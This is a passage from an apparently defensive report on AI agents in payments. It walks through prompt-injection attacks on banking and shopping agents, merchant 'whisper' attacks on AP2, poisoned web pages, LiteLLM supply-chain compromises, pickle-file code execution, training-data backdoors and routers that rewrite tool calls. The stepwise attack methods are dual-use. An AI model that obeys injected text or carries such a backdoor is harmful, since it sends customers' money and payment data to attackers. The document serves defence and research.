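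The same principle applies to a company's internal tools. At Binance, a tool that could not make changes on a colleague's computer would have been much less useful to an intruder. A deployment token that expired after a few minutes, or required a second engineer's approval, might have stopped the attackers at a later step. For the fake interview, Segal suggests an even easier precaution, running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards.

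### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A more ambitious approach changes how the agent works. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program that carries out the plan. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to pay this month's electricity invoice:

1. The planning model sees only the customer's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
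2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it cannot act on any instructions in the invoice.
3. The ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from. Before paying, it checks the values against rules set in advance.

Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. The text can still supply a false account number, as a forged invoice could with a human clerk. The rules have to guard against this, for example by blocking payment to an account number taken from a document unless the customer has paid that account before or confirms it.

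CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is moderate, but it may be larger for tasks where the agent must read something before deciding what to do. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, which interrupt customers often if they are strict and leave openings if they are loose.

CaMeL would not necessarily have prevented the Bunq attack. It controls which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not stop injected text from distorting a summary. A bank can reduce this danger by having the app display transactions directly instead of passing their descriptions through a model. It can also block links in the assistant's answers and never use the assistant to ask for a login, so that customers have reason to distrust such a request.

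### Confirmation and limits outside the model

Rivera Campos recommends human confirmation, the most familiar safeguard, for large, irreversible payments. It works only if the customer sees the real payee and amount. A hijacked model could describe a payment to a thief as the electricity bill, so ordinary software should produce the confirmation screen directly from the payment order. People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without reading, so it would make sense to ask only for new payees and unusual amounts.

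Other limits need no human attention. The payment system can cap how much an agent spends in a day or restrict it to known payees, whatever the model outputs. Lee similarly argues that telling a model to ignore outside instructions is not enough, and that the company should restrict what the model can reach and where it can send data.

A cap also makes the possible loss easier to estimate. If an attacker reaches N customers, the injection works on a share p of them and each agent can spend at most L a day, then the expected loss per day is at most

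N × p × L

With 10,000 customers, a 1% success rate and a $200 limit, the expected loss is $20,000. If the agents could empty accounts holding $3,000 on average, it would be $300,000. The bank can set the limit L exactly, but it can only estimate the success rate p, which may rise quickly once an attacker finds wording that works.

The wallet in the Bankr case had such a limit, but an outsider could remove it by sending a token. Only the account holder should be able to raise a limit, after a fresh identity check, and the agent should have no way to do so.

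Some new services let customers set their own loss limits. In August 2026 Binance launched Agent OS, which allows agents such as ChatGPT and Claude to trade on a user's account. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), it has no built-in loss limits and relies on those that users set for a subaccount, which holds a separate portion of their funds. This can work well for careful users who move only a small sum into the subaccount. A low default limit would also protect people who never open the settings.

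## Manipulating shopping agents that pay

A shopping agent is an AI agent that searches for products, fills a cart and pays on a customer's behalf. Like a bank's assistant, it can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. It also has to rely largely on sellers' descriptions to choose between products, so a dishonest seller can influence the choice without giving the agent any instructions.

Payment companies have concentrated instead on showing a merchant or bank that the customer authorised an agent's purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the customer authorised.

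### How AP2 handles a purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification released in April 2026, defines five roles. One company can play several of them.

| Role | What it does | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, assembles the cart and makes the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Credential Provider | Holds the customer's payment methods, like a digital wallet | Optional |
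| Merchant | Signs the checkout and supplies the goods | Optional |
| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Optional |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the customer the details and collects their approval | No |

There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the customer is paying and goes to the Credential Provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Ordinary code must check both mandates, even where a language model handles the rest of a role's communication.

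Suppose a customer asks an agent for headphones and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, which signs a checkout for one pair of headphones at $160.
2. The agent asks the Credential Provider which payment methods the customer has, and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. The Trusted Surface, perhaps a screen in a wallet app, displays them, and the customer approves with a fingerprint.
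4. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
5. The Credential Provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor send signed receipts.

A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the original, ties these documents together. If C is the checkout that the merchant signed and H is the hash function, both mandates must contain the same value:

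hash in Checkout Mandate = hash in Payment Mandate = H(C)

If someone raises the price to $170 after the customer approves, the new checkout has a different hash and the purchase fails.

The customer can also leave the agent to shop alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. In this mode, the customer approves open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists these limits, called constraints. They include the permitted payees, the payment method, the amount and how often the agent may reuse the mandate.

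When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that cart. The merchant and the Credential Provider check these against the customer's open mandates. If they cannot tell whether the cart meets the constraints, they can return an error that brings the customer back to approve it. The agent must wait for a rejection before it tries the same open mandate on another cart, because otherwise it might buy the shoes twice.

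### What the signatures prove

A valid mandate proves that the holder of a particular key approved a particular cart or set of limits, and that nobody has altered it since. The key may belong to the customer or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the merchant and the bank have to trust that the company asked the customer.

This protects against several attacks, such as a thief attaching a stolen Payment Mandate to a different cart or a merchant quietly raising the price after approval. But the signatures do not prove that the cart is what the customer wanted.

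Suppose the merchant also sells a similar pair of headphones for $210. In the listing for that pair, the merchant falsely claims that the $160 pair has been discontinued, so the agent puts the $210 pair in the cart. The customer sees a real product at its real price and approves. Every signature is valid, although the customer would have bought the cheaper pair if they had known it was in stock.

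### The first attacks on AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta reported a small experiment on version 0.1 of the protocol. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten without the instruction. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's request, for example by ignoring a preferred brand.

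In a second attack, a dishonest user tried to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's data. The attack succeeded in two of ten trials, and in three others the agent partly attempted the lookup.

With so few trials, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and from 6% to 51% for the data attack. The study used one shopping request and one model, and it measured the product's rank, not whether a customer approved the purchase.

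### Beyond the Mandate

Version 0.2 added defences against reusing old mandates and the mode in which the agent shops alone. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues examined the protocol more systematically in *Beyond the Mandate*. They identified 48 threats across five phases of a purchase and five ways of arranging the agents and their tools.

They scored each threat by combining a conventional severity score with a second score for how much features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, make it worse. Both run from 0 to 10:

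risk = 0.97 × (severity + agent score) / 2

The factor of 0.97 reflects that these attacks have been demonstrated but not yet seen in production. Feeding the agent misleading text before it drafts a mandate scored 8.3 for severity and 6.5 on the agent scale, which gives a risk of 7.2. The high-risk band begins at 7.0, and eight of the 48 threats reached it in at least one arrangement. Independent raters placed threats in the same band as the original rater in 111 of 120 cases, so the ranking is reasonably reproducible. Weighting the two scores equally is harder to justify, and a different weighting would probably move some threats into or out of the high-risk band.

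No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so the researchers built their own testbed. Their five demonstrations cover all eight high-risk threats.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker gains | Weakness the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a $50 camera may need up to $80 of authorisation | Permission to charge $80 | A consent check that a software update has loosened |
| Gives a tool nearly the same name as the real checkout tool | Live transaction details, then access to the Credential Provider's tools | A shared tool system that does not check who is calling |
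| Submits transaction references from a rival shop | The rival's customers' payment tokens | A Credential Provider that mixes different shops' records |
| Offers the agent a web address that differs from the real one by one character | A purchase under version 0.1, without the newer defences | Software that accepts near matches |
| Writes a low risk score into the payment data | Use of a stolen card without an extra identity check | Verifiers that trust an unsigned risk field |

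The camera attack shows how a customer can approve a broader mandate than they requested. The customer asked to spend no more than $50, and a separate language model was supposed to compare the draft mandate with that request. That model had been updated to accept differences that seemed justified by the context. The merchant's terms supplied a justification, and its quote listed a price range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The resulting mandate allowed the agent to pay up to $80 to anyone. The customer saw the $80 ceiling, described as headroom for the checkout, and approved it. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera. A fixed rule outside the model could have rejected any ceiling above $50.

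The attack on the risk field affects the fraud checks behind the purchase. In Google's sample code, the shopping agent fills in this field and nobody verifies it. A fraudster who runs the agent can therefore enter a low score and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra check. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting risk data only if an authorised source has signed it.

These demonstrations show that the attacks work where the listed weaknesses exist, but not how many real deployments will have them. Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner to help developers find such weaknesses. On their own testbed, it detected 50% to 100% of the applicable threats, depending on the arrangement. With several cooperating agents, it missed the misleading text that served as the justification in the camera attack.

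### Commands and false facts

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2 (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). Their "whisper attacks" fall into three families, all of which use text that a dishonest merchant could put in a product listing.

| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 scenarios |
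| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 scenarios |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim that favours a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 scenarios |

The sample code defaults to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose successor is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The success rates are not directly comparable, because Selection Whisper worked only 23.3% of the time on the older model. Upgrading therefore made the agent much easier to mislead.

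Louck and colleagues reached these figures after revising the wording over three rounds, during which the success rate rose from 32% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 56% for Branded Whisper. A dishonest merchant could afford to do the same, since running the 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost the researchers $7.35.

A successful Vault Whisper attack reveals a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not a full card number. Google accepted the researchers' report as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked on the sample code when they published.

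Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It worked 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. More capable models were not reliably safer. The attack at first appeared to fail completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because a length limit cut off the model's answers before it named a product. When the model could finish its answers, it chose the promoted product 61.9% of the time.

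A false claim is harder for a shopping agent to reject than a malicious command because it looks like ordinary product information. An instruction to fetch someone else's card details doesn't belong in a headphone listing, so developers can train a model to distrust it and build filters that look for similar wording. But listings often state correctly that a product is out of stock, and customers want the agent to take that into account. An agent that ignored all such statements would keep ordering products that the shop could not deliver.

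The agent therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether to believe the claim. Claude Opus 5 did well because it treated the claim as something to check. It turned down the unfamiliar premium brand, asked the merchant about availability or suggested a third product. Asking the merchant would not help much if the merchant was lying, so an agent would do better to check another shop or the manufacturer's website.

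Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed a similar pattern. It obeyed a command to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios were different.

Whether an assistant accepts a claim also depends on how the claim reaches it. When the researchers pasted one into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with the sentence removed. The assistant's premium model once flagged the page as an attempted prompt injection, but it accepted the claim in 11 of the other 12 trials. The protection was therefore weakest for fetched pages, where shoppers most need it because shopping agents read most listings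 that way.

### Bounding the loss

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on constraints to limit what a misled agent can do.

If the customer sets a maximum of M and the right product costs p, the agent can overspend by at most

M − p

A $200 limit on the $160 headphones caps the customer's loss at $40, while a $500 limit allows a loss of up to $340. Customers who don't know what a product should cost will tend to set a generous limit, which leaves them less protected.

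Louck and colleagues found that one of Google's two sample agents sets no constraints. The software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations, so every cart passes. The omission is less serious than it sounds because this agent is for purchases that the customer approves in person. But approval helps only if the customer can see that something is wrong, and the false claim about discontinued headphones would leave no sign on the approval screen. A developer who reused the sample for unattended purchases would also have to add the constraints.

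The other sample agent, for purchases without the customer present, does set a list of payees and a maximum amount. The researchers checked what these limits would have done to successful attacks on 27 models:

| Attack | Successful cases | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | Payee list blocks all |
| Inflated price | 534 | Maximum amount blocks all, if set at the requested price |
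| Unrequested item added at no extra cost | 597 | None blocked |
| Switch to a more expensive product | 567 | All blocked by a tight maximum, but not by a generous one |

Constraints do nothing against Vault Whisper, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a mandate to check.

### A-VIP and its limits

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It mostly ignores the wording of the merchant's text and checks whether each step stays within what the customer authorised.

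To stop Vault Whisper, A-VIP prevents the agent from naming a customer. The agent supplies only a session number, and ordinary software works out who is logged in. The software returns a single-use token valid for one cart and one merchant. An attacker can still inject text asking for another customer's cards, but the agent has no way to request them.

To stop Branded Whisper, A-VIP keeps a record of the products and prices that the merchant displayed. Before payment, it checks that:

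- every item in the cart appeared in the listing at the same price;
- the quantity is no more than the customer asked for;
- the total equals the sum of the items; and
- the money is going to the merchant that displayed the product.

These checks blocked every type of forged lookup and cart in the study without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They depend on an accurate record of the listing, which the researchers assume the shopping agent keeps. A developer should therefore have ordinary code write the record and make sure the language model can't alter it.

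Selection Whisper passes all these checks. In the researchers' tests, they blocked none of the 68 carts from successful attacks, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP can only draw the customer's attention to the choice. If the customer has not set a budget, it asks for confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that did not include a budget, but none of the 8 that did.

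A merchant can still get past this last defence by promoting a product that costs the same as the best match, or by bundling an unwanted accessory into a single listing. Some customers will also confirm without reading.

If a customer sets a budget of $250, a false claim can also lead the agent to buy a $210 product instead of a $160 one without prompting the customer. This is a problem for Louck and colleagues' argument that a stated budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. It would be safer to show the customer the cheaper product and the agent's reason for rejecting it whenever the price difference is large.

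A-VIP also includes a scanner for suspicious wording, but only as a secondary defence. When the researchers used other language models to rewrite the attacks, 79% of the Branded Whisper commands and 17% of the Vault Whisper commands got past it. The scanner also wrongly flagged 12% of the legitimate examples in a demanding test.

### Traps on live websites

Criminals have begun to put prompt injections on public websites to target AI agents that can make payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python software library. The criminals filled it with search terms so that an agent working on a programming problem might find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and gave it a payment link. The site also let the agent pay in cryptocurrency, and then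 displayed a fake key.

This scam combines a command with a false fact. Developers do sometimes need a licence to use software, and $3 falls within many spending limits. A list of permitted payees would have been a better safeguard than a spending cap.

Zscaler, a security company, tested the site on 26 language models, using an agent that could make simulated payments without a spending limit. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the official address. Two of the 26 models accepted it as official in at least one test, but none did when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site.

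No real customer's agent is confirmed to have paid through the fake documentation site. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the site requested, which may have come from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated incident summary, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's findings do not support that.

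Other researchers have found similar traps. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, lists unauthorised transactions among the aims of injections on live pages. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

It is hard to tell how common these traps are. When Google scanned a large archive of public web pages, many apparent injections turned out to be research papers and articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website owners who did not use the more advanced methods found in research. The scan looked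 for known attack patterns, so it would probably miss a plain false statement about stock.

### Other payment schemes and who bears the loss

AP2 is one of several schemes for agent payments, some of which can work together. For example, AP2's sample code includes a purchase that uses x402, a cryptocurrency payment protocol from Coinbase.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent to the merchant's server, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed jointly with Google according to Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, records what the customer authorised. Agentic Payment Research's *Security and Trust* describes the other two approaches. In OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the customer confirms a purchase in ChatGPT and Stripe issues a token for that cart. With x402, a signature authorises the transfer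 of a limited amount of USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar.

| Scheme | What authorises the payment | What happens if the customer objects |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates | The mandates and receipts serve as evidence, and the payment method's own rules apply |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The card payment itself, with proof of the agent's identity | The customer can dispute the card payment |
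| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | A signed record of the customer's instructions | The record serves as evidence in a card dispute |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The customer's confirmation and a token for that cart | The customer can dispute the payment if it was by card |
| x402 | A signed cryptocurrency transfer | There is no chargeback, so the customer has to ask the recipient for a refund |

None of these forms of authorisation settles who should pay when a merchant misleads an agent. AP2 specifies how to verify the evidence but leaves others to handle disputes. Unlike x402 users, card customers can ask for a chargeback, but they may not get one.

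In the headphones example, the customer's mandate would help the merchant in a dispute, because it proves that the customer approved the $210 pair at the correct price, and the merchant delivered that pair. The false claim was in the listing for the $160 pair, which need not appear in either mandate. A shopping agent could give the customer a better chance by keeping a dated copy of every listing it relied on, preferably signed by the merchant.

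## Tampering with models and software supplied by third parties

A payment firm usually builds only part of an AI system. Suppose a processor wants an assistant that reads customers' disputes and proposes refunds. It might download a language model's weights, fine-tune them (train them further) on dispute records from a data company, and run the result with open-source libraries. It might send harder cases to a larger model hosted by another company, using a router (a service that forwards requests to several model providers). An attacker who alters any of these can influence the assistant without breaking into the processor's own systems.

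| What the firm takes from others | What an attacker could alter | What the firm could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Add a backdoor | A file that differs from the publisher's, but rarely the backdoor itself |
| Fine-tuning data | Add examples that teach a backdoor | Odd records and unknown sources, if someone checks |
| Software libraries | Add code that steals passwords and keys | Known malware, and connections to unfamiliar addresses |
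| Model files | Add code that runs when the file loads | Suspicious instructions, if a scanner reads the file first |
| Hosted interface | Change the model or its standing instructions | Different answers to a fixed set of test questions |
| Router | Copy or rewrite requests and replies | Some suspicious commands, but not silent copying |
| Tool connector | Return false results, or add malicious code in an update | Changed code, if the connector runs on the firm's own computers |
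| AI feature in an existing product | Anything in the list above, inside a product the firm approved before it contained AI | The new feature, if the vendor's release notes mention it |

### Model files that run code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, so loading one ought to be harmless. But many models come in a Python format called pickle, which can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an attacker can add to them:

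1. The attacker takes a working model and inserts an instruction that starts another program.
2. The attacker uploads the file to a public model hub, perhaps under a name that resembles a well-known model's.
3. An engineer at the payment firm loads the file to try the model. Python carries out the instructions in order, including the extra one.
4. The attacker's program runs with the engineer's permissions. The model also loads and works normally, so the engineer has no reason to suspect anything.

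Testing the model's accuracy does not prevent this attack, which happens when the model is loaded, before any test can run. A safer format such as safetensors stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also block most pickle instructions by default.

Some models and datasets need their own Python scripts to load, so a download can include unsafe code even if the weights file is safe. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) cites the discovery of nine malicious dataset-loading scripts on Hugging Face, a large public hub. A firm can refuse to run loading scripts, or run them only on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

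### The two LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects a firm's programs to more than 100 language-model services. A LiteLLM server often holds the firm's keys to all the services it uses, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers got malicious code into its releases twice in 2026.

In March, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A tampered copy of Trivy stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The attackers then used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that one version contained a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the credential theft. PyPI blocked the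 package within hours, but *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a rebuilt release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. In October, an attacker still released a malicious version through the official process.

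The attack traces back to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM removed the file but did not revoke the key. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the exposed key eventually led to the theft of three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The approval step was no longer an independent check, because the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, as Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

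On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, which contained malicious code. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what the code collected, including cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, and keys to model services. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the code ran every time Python started.

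The package was on PyPI for about two hours. Martin reports that the cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. There were probably far fewer victims, because automated build systems often download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

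Firms that had already pinned LiteLLM to a specific version avoided the October release. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the attack affected those who installed the package during the two hours without specifying a version, or who ran one of four container images. Waiting a week before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks.

But delaying updates can leave known flaws unpatched. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a flaw in earlier versions of LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the server send its provider keys to an address of the user's choice. Fixes were available from 9 August, and a firm that stayed on an old version remained exposed. A sensible policy is to delay ordinary updates and review urgent security fixes individually.

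At least one other package of this kind has carried a credential stealer, as LiteLLM did. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes the stealer, which ran every time Python started and looked for Microsoft Azure and GitHub secrets.

### How a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

A credential stealer has to send its findings somewhere, which gives the firm a chance to notice. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no extra code and makes no unusual connections. In the refund assistant, it could work like this:

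1. The attacker trains a language model on ordinary text, plus examples in which a rare phrase is always followed by approval of a request.
2. The attacker publishes the weights, and the processor downloads them.
3. The processor fine-tunes the model on its own dispute records. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on those records. None of them contains the phrase, so the backdoor causes no errors and the training does not directly remove it.
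4. The processor tests the model on other disputes, which also lack the phrase. The model passes.
5. The attacker submits a false dispute containing the phrase, and the assistant recommends a refund.

Fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. How often this happens is unclear, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) calls earlier findings inconclusive. One study found that backdoors lasted through later training, but it only tested models with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Another found that backdoors were more likely to last in larger models, but they had not been planted during the original training.

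AI agents give attackers more ways to plant backdoors. *Malice in Agentland* demonstrates backdoors that enter through fine-tuning data, through a base model that already contains one, and through the environment in which the agent works. The last route matters for firms that train on recordings of their agents' sessions, because strangers write many of the web pages and messages in those sessions.

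Fraud models have a similar weakness. A vendor that sells a finished fraud model, or anyone who has broken into the vendor's systems, controls the data and labels needed to plant a backdoor like those of Tajalli and colleagues.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption that larger language models are harder to poison. Researchers had expected this because, if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, the amount of poisoned text needed would grow with the model.

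The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing the opening of an ordinary document followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including versions with different amounts of clean text.

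The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training text was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

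Earlier work assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the training data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could put 250 documents on the public web, but the attacker also needs the developer to collect them and not filter them out.

The researchers deliberately gave the trigger a simple effect, gibberish, which is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training and probably easy for a model to learn. An attacker could use it to disrupt an assistant, but the firm would notice. Teaching a model to approve false refunds while still giving sensible answers is harder, and the experiment does not show how many documents that would take. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from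 English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

The fine-tuning tests are closer to what a payment firm does. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The processor in the example therefore could not rely on buying more good dispute records to dilute the bad ones.

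This result does not necessarily apply to fraud models, where the volume of genuine payments is one of the main protections against poisoning. A thief's transfers resemble genuine ones, so training on genuine payments reduces their effect on the model. But a rare trigger phrase appears in no genuine example, so training on clean data does not weaken the model's response to it.

### Routers that rewrite replies

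Firms use routers to manage keys and costs, and to switch providers when one fails. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the full text of every request and reply exists unencrypted inside the router while it handles them. A dishonest operator could exploit this as follows:

1. The processor enters the router's address in its software in place of the model provider's. Encryption protects the request only as far as the router.
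2. The router adds its own credential for the provider and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.
3. The model replies with a tool call, an instruction for the processor's software to refund $160 to the original card.
4. The router replaces the card with another account and leaves the rest of the tool call unchanged.
5. The software receives a correctly formatted tool call and carries it out.

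The software cannot compare the tool call with the original because it never receives the original. Crosley notes that no major provider signed its tool calls when researchers first measured this problem.

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers, collected 400 free ones, and ran an agent through each in an isolated environment.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
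|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows total 26, but only nine routers were caught altering tool calls. A router can steal a credential by copying it, without changing anything the customer receives.

Two of the nine hid their tampering in ways that a short trial would have missed. One did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was running without human approval on software projects written in Rust or Go.

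Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out the business services that a bank would be more likely to use, so it is poor evidence of how many banks' routers are malicious. But a router can pass requests on to other routers that the customer did not choose. When Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, resellers added them to their own services. The decoys carried 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without asking for approval.

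Payment firms use coding agents to help write their software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that the agents' replies can contain file edits and changes to the libraries a program uses. A router could therefore plant a weakness that stays in a firm's code after the firm stops using the router.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways to block or flag altered commands. The first blocked downloads from unapproved websites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped every attack in the basic test but also blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew the rule got past it every time by placing the malicious code on an approved site. The second looked for unusual commands. It flagged 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones, with 6.7% false alarms.

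Payment systems can use a stricter rule. If ordinary software sends refunds only to the card that made the purchase, changing the account in the tool call does not redirect the money. The router could still change the amount, so the software should also cap each refund at the original price.

Detecting every alteration would require the provider to sign each tool call together with a random number from the customer, so that nobody could reuse an old call. Signing would not stop a router from copying secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. This could keep the operator from reading the traffic, as long as someone has checked the program.

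### Tool connectors and features that change later

A tool connector links an agent to a service such as a customer database. Unlike a router, it usually receives only the requests meant for its own tool, but it can return false results. For example, a connector for checking delivery records could falsely report that a parcel never arrived, and the refund assistant could then issue a refund that appears justified.

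*MalTool* (2026) lists three conditions for an attack through a malicious tool: someone installs it, the agent chooses it for a task, and its code does something harmful. The code may be harmless at first. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied AI "skills", add-on packages for agents, and inserted credential-stealing code later. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. A firm that reviews a connector once and then accepts automatic updates will run later versions it has not reviewed.

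Vendors may also add AI features to products already in use. A case-management system that passed a security review years ago may, after an update, send case notes to a language model. The Financial Stability Board reports that some international banks check vendors' release notes for new AI features they have not approved. This works only if the vendor mentions the feature, so it helps to require notice in the contract as well.

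### What each defence can verify

| Defence | What it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights or packages | That someone with the publisher's key, or control of its release system, signed this exact file | Anything malicious that entered before signing |
| Safe file format | That the weights file contains no code to run | A backdoor in the numbers, or a script that comes with them |
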